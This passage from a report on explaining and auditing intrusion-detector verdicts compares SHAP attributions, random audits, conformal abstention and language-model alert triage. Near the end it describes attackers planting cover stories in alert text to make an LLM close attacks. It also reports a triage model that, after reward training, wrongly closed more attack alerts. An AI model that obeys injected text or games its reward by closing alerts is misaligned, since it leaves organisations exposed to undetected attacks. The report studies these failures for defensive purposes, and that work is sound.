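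One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty that identified passages that agreed or conflicted. The control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
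| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Certainty had a clearer effect. Participants used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. "High" meant anything above 50%, so the experiment included verdicts that would count as ambiguous in a security detector. The main results also don't separate out verdicts that were both certain and wrong, which would be the closest match for a confident error.

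The last row is the most relevant to security. People who had an explanation read less of the evidence. Reading less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the documents were short and one click away. An analyst who has to search three systems for the original logs has a stronger reason to read only the explanation.

#### Explanations that respond to trust

An explanation can also give reasons why the AI might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the correct answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

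Trust affected how people treated the next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore chose which explanation to show based on participants' trust in the AI. When trust was below 5, participants saw reasons why the AI's answer might be right. This reduced wrongful rejections in those moments by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, they saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, which reduced wrongful acceptance by 10% to 23%.

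The supporting explanations helped most when the AI was overconfident. People had lost trust in the overconfident AI more often, and the explanations helped mainly by persuading them to accept correct answers they would otherwise have rejected, rather than by exposing confident errors.

The explanations that argued against the AI are the better example to follow for catching its errors. They worked when people saw them only when their trust in the AI was high. When people saw them every time, the benefit shrank, and with the overconfident AI, people made worse high-trust decisions than they did with no explanation. A ten-second pause without an explanation also made people less likely to wrongly accept the AI's output, so slowing people down may account for part of the effect.

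This supports explaining selectively, but based on the person's trust rather than the detector's score. Security teams would find this approach hard to copy. Participants learned the right answer within seconds, whereas an analyst may never learn it. Srinivasan and Thomason also could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone, so a system would have to keep asking analysts how much they trusted it.

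#### Evidence from security analysts

None of these experiments tested security analysts. The closest equivalent is the graduate student who read SHAP charts. The HuntGPT study in Ndichu and colleagues' survey did involve analysts, but the reported result is how much time they saved, not how many errors they caught.

Chowdhury and Tanvir study alert triage directly, but with simulated analysts. To represent people who misread an uncalibrated confidence display, they raised the threshold for escalating an alert from 0.50 to 0.70. Missed attacks rose from 23,693 to 32,490 with a logistic regression, but only from 27,400 to 27,509 with a random forest, where false alarms fell enough to reduce the total cost slightly.

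These numbers count the attacks that scored between the two thresholds. That a confidence display makes real analysts behave this way is an assumption. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 participants, 15 of them practitioners, but it would compare ways of displaying confidence rather than test the effect of explaining only uncertain alerts. That effect on analysts' decisions therefore still has to be inferred from research on puzzles, diagnoses and fact-checking.

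### What a missing explanation costs

The harm from leaving a confident error unexplained depends on how someone would have used the explanation. An analyst might have used it to catch the error at the time, an investigator might have used it later as a record, or an engineer might have used it to find a recurring fault in the detector.

#### Catching the error at the time

Leaving confident verdicts unexplained probably loses little when the error is a missed attack. Nobody has time to read a million explanations of benign verdicts, and programs that read them flag too many events. If the second model with SHAP values performed as well on a working network as it did on CIC-IDS2017, it would flag about 50,000 of a million events and catch one or two of three missed attacks.

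Confident false alarms are different because an analyst already has the alert open and most alerts are wrong. The detector in the earlier example raises 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones in a million events. The graduate student recognised 30 of 48 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 2 of 105 detected attacks. At those rates, the charts would help an analyst clear about 6,250 false alarms, saving more than 1,000 hours at ten minutes each, but would also lead the analyst to dismiss about two real attacks. Whether the time saved justifies those misses depends on the attacks. A gate that explains only uncertain events loses this potential saving for every confident false alarm, such as one triggered by the company's own vulnerability scanner.

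#### A record for later investigation

Months after a break-in, investigators may want to know why the detector missed it. If the system kept the event's features and a copy of the detector, TreeSHAP can still compute the same attribution it would have produced on the day of the attack. At Tolay's speeds, explaining 10,000 events around an incident would take three seconds for XGBoost and 23 minutes for the random forest.

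Keeping the features also takes little storage. With 39 features at four bytes each, a million events take up 156 megabytes. An attribution has one number per feature, so storing attributions would take another 156 megabytes and give investigators less information than the events themselves.

A skipped explanation can't be produced later if the system deletes its records or overwrites old versions of the detector. Explanations written by a language model are also harder to reproduce because, as Raval and colleagues note, commercial models change without notice. If an analyst closed an alert after reading such an explanation, the system should keep the text. When the detector confidently misses an attack, it raises no alert for an analyst to read, so there is no original text to keep.

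#### Finding systematic faults

A thousand attributions that all rest on the same time-to-live value point to a fault in the detector, though a single odd attribution may be an accident. Engineers can look for such patterns without knowing which verdicts were wrong. This may be the most valuable use of explanations for confident verdicts, because correcting one fault can prevent many missed attacks.

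The patterns still need interpretation. In the power-grid system, the destination port and the rate of returning packets were among the most influential features, and Popoola and colleagues conclude that the model captures meaningful traffic behaviour. But the destination port could equally have been influential because the simulated attacks happened to use particular ports. Engineers would have to test that, for instance by running the same attacks on other ports.

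If engineers study only the explanations that the gate allows, for scores from 0.40 to 0.60, they see cases in which the detector's reasons roughly cancel out. A feature that pushes scores down to 0.03 will be rare among these cases, even if it hides many attacks. To find it, engineers need explanations of confident verdicts. A sample of a few thousand would be enough, and they can compute these explanations at any time from stored events.

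## How else could the same effort be spent?

A team that puts a price on mistakes would often choose different events from those in a band around 0.5.

### Explaining by expected loss

Take an event that the detector classified as benign. Let p be the probability that it is an attack, L the loss if the attack goes unnoticed, h the chance that an explanation leads someone to discover it, and c the cost of producing and reading the explanation. On average the explanation prevents a loss of p × L × h, so it is worth having when

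p × L × h > c.

Suppose L is $100,000, h is 0.1 and c is $5, which pays for five minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. The rule then selects every benign verdict with p above 5 / (100,000 × 0.1), or 0.0005. The stolen-password event scored 0.03, which is 60 times that limit, so the rule selects it even though its score is far from the band.

The weak point is h, which nobody has measured. The attribution for the stolen password looks like the one for any harmless web connection, so its h might be 0.001 rather than 0.1. The limit would then be 0.05, and the event would no longer qualify. The formula also allows the money to be spent on something other than an explanation. For example, looking up where the employee usually logs in might also cost about $5 and be far more likely to expose the intruder.

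The rule can also select more events than a team can afford to explain. In the invented day of a million events, 990,000 benign verdicts had a score of 0.002. Explaining each one would cost $5 and prevent an average loss of $20, so the rule selects them all, at a total cost of nearly $5 million a day. A team with a fixed budget would instead rank events by p × L × h / c and explain them in that order until the money runs out. The table ranks four invented benign verdicts, with h at 0.1 and c at $5.

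| Event | Score | Loss if missed | Loss prevented, on average | Per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with a stolen password | 0.03 | $100,000 | $300 | 60 |
| Login to the payroll server | 0.0004 | $5,000,000 | $200 | 40 |
| Tablet on the visitors' wireless network | 0.45 | $500 | $22.50 | 4.5 |
| Office laptop | 0.002 | $10,000 | $2 | 0.4 |

Explaining only the alerts in a band from 0.40 to 0.60 would cover just the tablet. If $10 were spent in the order of the ranking, it would go to explaining the stolen password and the payroll server.

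If L, h and c are the same for every event, the ranking follows the score alone. It works like the threshold that Tolay set on validation misses, except that the budget determines the cut-off. The ranking's advantage comes from knowing which systems matter. It also depends on calibration at very low scores, which is hard to check. If the true probability for the payroll login were 0.00004, the login would rank below the tablet. An attack from an unfamiliar family may score even lower, and then only a very large L could bring it near the top.

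### Auditing confident verdicts at random

A random sample needs no score at all. If a share r of confident verdicts are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that must be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r.

At an error rate of 0.2%, the audit needs about 1,500 cases, or 125 hours at five minutes each. If 1,500 cases contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.2%.

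Such an audit estimates how common errors are but catches very few of them. If a million confident verdicts have an error rate of 0.2%, 2,000 of them are wrong, and an audit of 1,500 verdicts would find about three of those errors. The estimate is also rough, because three errors in 1,500 cases are compatible with a true rate from 0.04% to 0.6%.

Audits are nearly useless for raw traffic. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, Tolay's XGBoost would miss about three attacks in a million events, so an audit would have to review about a million events to have a good chance of finding one. Audits are much better suited to closed alerts, which are fewer and more often wrong.

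Some security companies already audit alerts this way. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes reviewing 20 of about 500 alerts a day. If 2% of the alerts had errors, a day's sample would include an error about a third of the time. At 20 a day, reviewing 1,500 alerts would take 75 days. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that Intezer's analysts check a random 5% of the alerts its software processes. PwC, which has built an AI agent to review every ticket, says the usual sample is about 10% of tickets. Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, recommends checking a sample of AI-written security analyses, because checking every one by hand would cancel most of the time saved.

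The reviewer also has to recognise errors. A reviewer who misses half of them will measure only half the true error rate, so an audit should draw on evidence that the detector didn't have.

A team can also sample important systems more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. If it checks one in ten verdicts on the payroll server and one in 10,000 elsewhere, each error it finds on the payroll server counts as ten and each error it finds elsewhere counts as 10,000.

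### Novelty

A detector can score an event as harmless even though the account has never done anything like it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests whether signs of unusual behaviour help, using a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Its behaviour baselines learn what is normal for each person, device and program, then flag combinations never seen before and volumes far from the average.

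One such signal proves little, so the system combines them, along with alerts from ordinary detection rules, into a risk score for each person or device. A signal with weight w changes the risk R to

R ← 1 − (1 − R)(1 − w).

Three signals with a weight of 0.3 raise the risk from 0 to 0.66. The weight also depends on how often the signal occurs:

w = s / (1 + f/10),

where s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day, and 0.008 if it fires a thousand times.

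Most of the improvement came from this discount. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the baselines alone found 7% of attacks, combining signals without the strong discount found 10%, and combining them with it found 49%.

The closest match to the stolen password was a set of 39 cases in which someone copied unusually large amounts of data. No method that stayed within the false-alarm limit caught any of them until the study added a baseline for how much each user normally reads from each table at each hour. The baseline caught 29 of the 39 with no additional false alarms. Since it was added after the other methods had missed these cases, the result shows that the right signal can expose such an attack, but not that a team would have thought of it in time.

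Novelty is a poor sign of an attack when harmless new events are common. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the system found only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. The simulation is a favourable test because it logs everything and links every account to its devices. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the novelty signals fired 32,000 times a day. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the study's methods detected activity by the red team, the people hired to play attackers, only once.

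### Disagreement between investigators

Disagreement among several models can reveal errors that no single score shows. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* has data on disagreement between five ways of prompting one language model, GPT-4.1, rather than between different models. With each approach, the model searched the logs and then decided whether to escalate or dismiss each of the same 1,247 alerts.

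| Decisions | Attack alerts | Benign alerts | Share that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five escalated | 32 | 0 | 100% |
| The five disagreed | 167 | 143 | 54% |
| All five dismissed | 26 | 879 | 2.9% |

The best single approach caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts. If analysts reviewed every alert that at least one approach escalated, they would see 199 of the attack alerts and 143 benign ones, together about 27% of all alerts. The system would have to investigate each alert five times.

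The other 26 attack alerts are equivalent to confident errors, because all five approaches agreed on the wrong answer. Only two of them had log lines identical to benign ones, so the evidence for most of the rest may have been available. Different language models might have disagreed more, but the study did not test that.

### Attributions for every event, text for a few

TreeSHAP can compute attributions for an XGBoost model fast enough to cover every event, and a team can call a language model only when an analyst opens an event. The team then only has to decide which attributions to read.

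Reviewers could group benign verdicts by the feature that lowered the score most and check 40 examples from each group. Tolay's dataset has 39 features, so this would take at most 1,560 checks, about as many as the random audit. A fault like the detector's reliance on a time-to-live value would show up as a large group of verdicts based on an odd feature. The stolen password case would not stand out, because ordinary features lowered its score.

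Explaining a random forest's predictions is too slow for this, but computing attributions for a random audit of 1,500 cases would take only three and a half minutes.

### Explaining later

A team that stores features and old detector versions can also wait to generate explanations until there is a reason to. After a break-in, the events around it are far more likely to be part of an attack than they seemed at the time, so explanations are more useful, but some of the loss has already happened by then.

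Decisions by a language model require a fuller record. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* proposes AIDA, a system that keeps a ledger of every search, the results, the proposed verdict, any objections and the final decision. AIDA never overwrites entries, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. An investigator can therefore see months later whether AIDA closed an alert because the evidence looked harmless or because it had hardly any evidence.

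Running the model again is not a reliable substitute. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reran a smaller Gemini model on all 169 alerts, and every alert's verdict stayed the same. Gemini 4's verdicts could vary between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Kisielewicz and colleagues used to set the edges of a band, can also determine when a program may act without a person. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* uses it to name the type of attack behind an alert:

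1. Take n attack alerts of known type. For each, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct type.
2. Sort these numbers and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 200 alerts and an α of 5%, this is the 191st.
3. For a new alert, list every attack type with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If the list has exactly one entry, the program uses it. Otherwise, the alert goes to an analyst.

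If q is 0.8, a type needs a probability of at least 0.2 to be listed. An alert with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 has one type on its list, so the program acts. An alert with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 has two, so an analyst decides.

On average, the list omits the correct type at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated, but the old and new alerts must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in traffic or an attacker who adapts breaks this condition.

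#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to wrong automatic labels as a share of all attack alerts, so a program that labels few alerts can meet it even if many of its labels are wrong. With the language model Gemma-2 9B on one dataset, the program labelled 9.9% of alerts, and 36.3% of those labels were wrong. These wrong labels made up 3.6% of all alerts, which is within the limit.

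The remedy is to also require the program to label a minimum share of alerts. If it labels at least 80% of alerts, and wrong labels make up at most 5% of all alerts, then at most 6.25% (5/80) of its labels are wrong. Most of the tested systems did well by this standard. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the program correctly labelled 83.4% of alerts on average. About 200 labelled attacks were enough for calibration.

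These tests used only attacks, so they can't show how many attacks a system would dismiss as benign. To limit that number, a team has to set the threshold for closing events on known attacks, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did for web requests. An average error rate over all events would be meaningless, because when one event in 10,000 is an attack, closing everything is wrong only 0.01% of the time.

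A stricter limit on missed attacks requires more known attacks as examples. The position in step 2 can't be higher than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. That is 19 known attacks for a limit of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the method can't close any alerts.

#### When the traffic changes

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested the effect of altering features that an attacker can control, such as packet counts and durations. The lists were meant to contain the correct label 95% of the time, but after random alterations they did so 85% of the time on HIKARI-2021, 39% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 9% on RT-IoT2022.

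Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of alterations brought all three back to about 95%. But on CIC-IDS-2018, the lists then had an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels, so nearly every event would go to an analyst. The results also varied widely between attack types, with one type's label appearing only 48% of the time. Using a separate threshold for each type raised that to 98%.

Deliberate attacks did more damage than random changes. Li simulated an attacker who tried 20 alterations of each record and kept the one that most lowered the model's probability for the correct label. Even after recalibration, the share of lists that contained the correct label fell to between 76% and 88% on CIC-IDS-2018, depending on the language model and the size of the alterations.

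Li's strongest defence uses only features that the attacker can't affect, even indirectly. On RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attempts changed the model's input, as the defence guarantees. But it reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic from more than 99% to between 86% and 92%. Li altered records rather than real packets, so some of the attacks may be impossible in practice.

### When a language model closes alerts

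Wrongly closing an alert may remove the last chance that anyone will look at it. A confident error can therefore do the most harm when alerts are closed automatically, and an hour of checking is likely to be most useful there.

#### Limits on what the model may close

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compares several rules for closing alerts. The simplest, which produced the losses described earlier, closes an alert when the language model labels it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. A stricter rule requires a confidence of 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9. The table shows how many of 39 detected attacks had no open alert left under each rule.

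| Rule | Attacks lost | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0 | 32.7 |
| Smaller Gemini model, simple rule | 17 | 2.7 |
| Smaller Gemini model, strict rule | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4, simple rule | 12 | 3.3 |

The study's recommended system leaves fewer decisions to the model. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, and the strict rule applies to the rest. In three simulations, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached analysts whatever the model's output. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's output, and none were lost. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

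In three new simulations, Gemini 4 lost four of the 23 attacks it decided. This only partly conflicts with losing none of 25, which by the audit formula makes only a loss rate above about 12% unlikely. Far more attacks, 82 of the 209 in the original simulations, never raised an alert. Among attack types the study set aside when tuning the rules, the system found only 14 of 81.

Attackers can also try to mislead the model by writing a cover story into text that appears in the alert, such as a command line or a user's stated reason for access. The story might be that a debugger was "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix". In the study, another model invented such stories and tried again after each failure. Under the simple rule, eight attempts were enough to make the smaller Gemini model close 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have left open. Under the strict rule, the figure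 was 30%. For Gemini 4, with four attempts, the figures were 17% and 8%. A written explanation for such a closure would probably repeat the cover story.

A rule that selects alerts by confidence is useless if the confidence never varies. A small model trained for triage in the same study gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. After a short training run, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks on which it gave a decision.

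Further training with rewards made the small model close more alerts, possibly because of how the study set the rewards. Closing an alert earned +1 if it was a false alarm and −1 if it was an attack. Sending it to an analyst earned 0 or +0.5 respectively. For an alert with attack probability p, closing pays better when

(1 − p) − p > 0.5p,

which is true for any p below 0.4. If a review costs $5 and always uncovers a $100,000 attack, closing makes sense only when p is below 0.00005. On attack types missing from its training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before this training and between 43% and 86% after it.

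#### A higher standard for closing than for escalating

AIDA takes a different approach because the five simpler ones often wrongly classified alerts as harmless when their searches returned no records. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in that situation, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

AIDA must find concrete evidence of an attack before it escalates an alert. It can close an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges that verdict, and a third decides. On average, AIDA searched 4.8 times before closing an alert and 2.3 times before escalating one.

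It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while every simpler approach missed at least 40.4%. It also sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, more than the 8.5% to 14.0% sent by the simpler approaches. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost $0.11, so a centre with 20,000 alerts a day would pay about $2,200 a day to investigate them all.

The debate between agents does not explain the drop in missed attacks, because all 31 proposals that the deciding agent overturned were to escalate benign alerts. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. A team that cares mostly about missed attacks might therefore do nearly as well with the first agent alone.

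However, the test was narrow, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy web scanning, which leave many related records to find. AIDA missed all three alerts from another kind of scan. In a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20.

#### A second model that estimates the confidence

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reason about suspicious activity on Windows computers before labelling it malicious or benign. The reasoning made the label's probability useless as a measure of confidence. The model has already written its conclusion before it gives the label, so it assigns the label a very high probability whether the label is right or wrong.

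They therefore trained another model, a calibrator, to estimate from the detection, the reasoning and the label how likely the label is to be correct. Without this training, the calibrator gave every case nearly the same confidence, so no threshold could separate the cases that were safe to close from the rest.

Analysts were comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed detections were benign. Khanna and colleagues set the threshold to meet this target on two weeks of validation data, then tested it on the following week. They compared the system with a simpler model that gives a label without reasoning. The last two rows are estimates that assume about 40% of the 42,686 test detections were benign, a share inferred from other published scores.

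| | Reasoning and calibrator | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Closed detections that were benign, validation | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Closed detections that were benign, test | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Share of benign detections closed, test | 64.8% | 21.8% |
| Detections closed in the test week | about 12,000 | about 3,800 |
| Malicious detections among them | about 1,100 | about 60 |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise how many more benign detections their system closes, but about one in eight of the extra detections it closed was malicious. They estimate that an analyst needs around an hour per detection. At $60 an hour, closing the extra detections saves money only if wrongly closing a malicious one costs less than about $480 on average. The cost could be that low, since the security software may already have blocked some of the malware.

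A random audit would have revealed the problem with little effort. Suppose the team checks 100 closed detections and raises the threshold if it finds five or more errors. It would raise the threshold about 5% of the time if 2% of closures are wrong, as intended, and about 95% of the time if 9.2% are wrong. The audit takes 100 hours, while the system saves about 12,000 hours in a week.

CrowdStrike, where Khanna and colleagues work, sells a triage agent that gives a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation, and lets customers set their own criteria for closing alerts. The company reports more than 98% agreement with its own analysts. That figure alone doesn't show whether automatic closure is safe, because if one alert in a hundred were an attack, a program that closed everything would match perfect analysts' verdicts 99% of the time. Customers need to know how many of the closed alerts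 were attacks, which they can measure with their own audit.

### The options side by side

The costs below come from the examples and studies above, so they indicate scale rather than what a particular team would pay.

| Method | Main cost | Confident errors it can reach | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain band, 0.40 to 0.60 | Explanations for under 0.5% of events in Tolay's balanced test | None | Every error outside the band |
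| Threshold set on validation misses | Explanations for about half of benign events | Most missed attacks of familiar kinds | New kinds of attack |
| Expected-loss ranking | About $5 per event, plus an estimate of what each system is worth | Low-scoring attacks on valuable systems | Attacks with scores near zero, unless the possible loss is enormous |
| Random audit | About 125 hours for 1,500 cases | Any kind, in proportion to how common it is | Nearly all individual errors, and those the reviewer can't recognise |
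| Novelty signals | Little computing, but many false alarms in busy logs | Attacks that are unusual for the account or device | Attacks that look like the account's normal activity |
| Disagreement between models | Several investigations per alert | Errors that only some of the models make | Errors that all the models share |
| Attributions for every event | 5 minutes per million events with XGBoost, 39 hours with a random forest | Faults that affect many verdicts | Attacks with an ordinary attribution |
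| Stored inputs | Storage for features, detector versions and model decisions | Any error that comes to light later | Errors while there is still time to stop the attack |
| Conformal abstention | About 200 labelled attacks, and regular recalibration | A known share of familiar attacks | Changed traffic, new attacks and attackers who adapt |
| Language model triage with limits on closure | About $0.01 to $0.11 per alert | Mostly confident false alarms | Attacks that raise no alert, and convincing cover stories |
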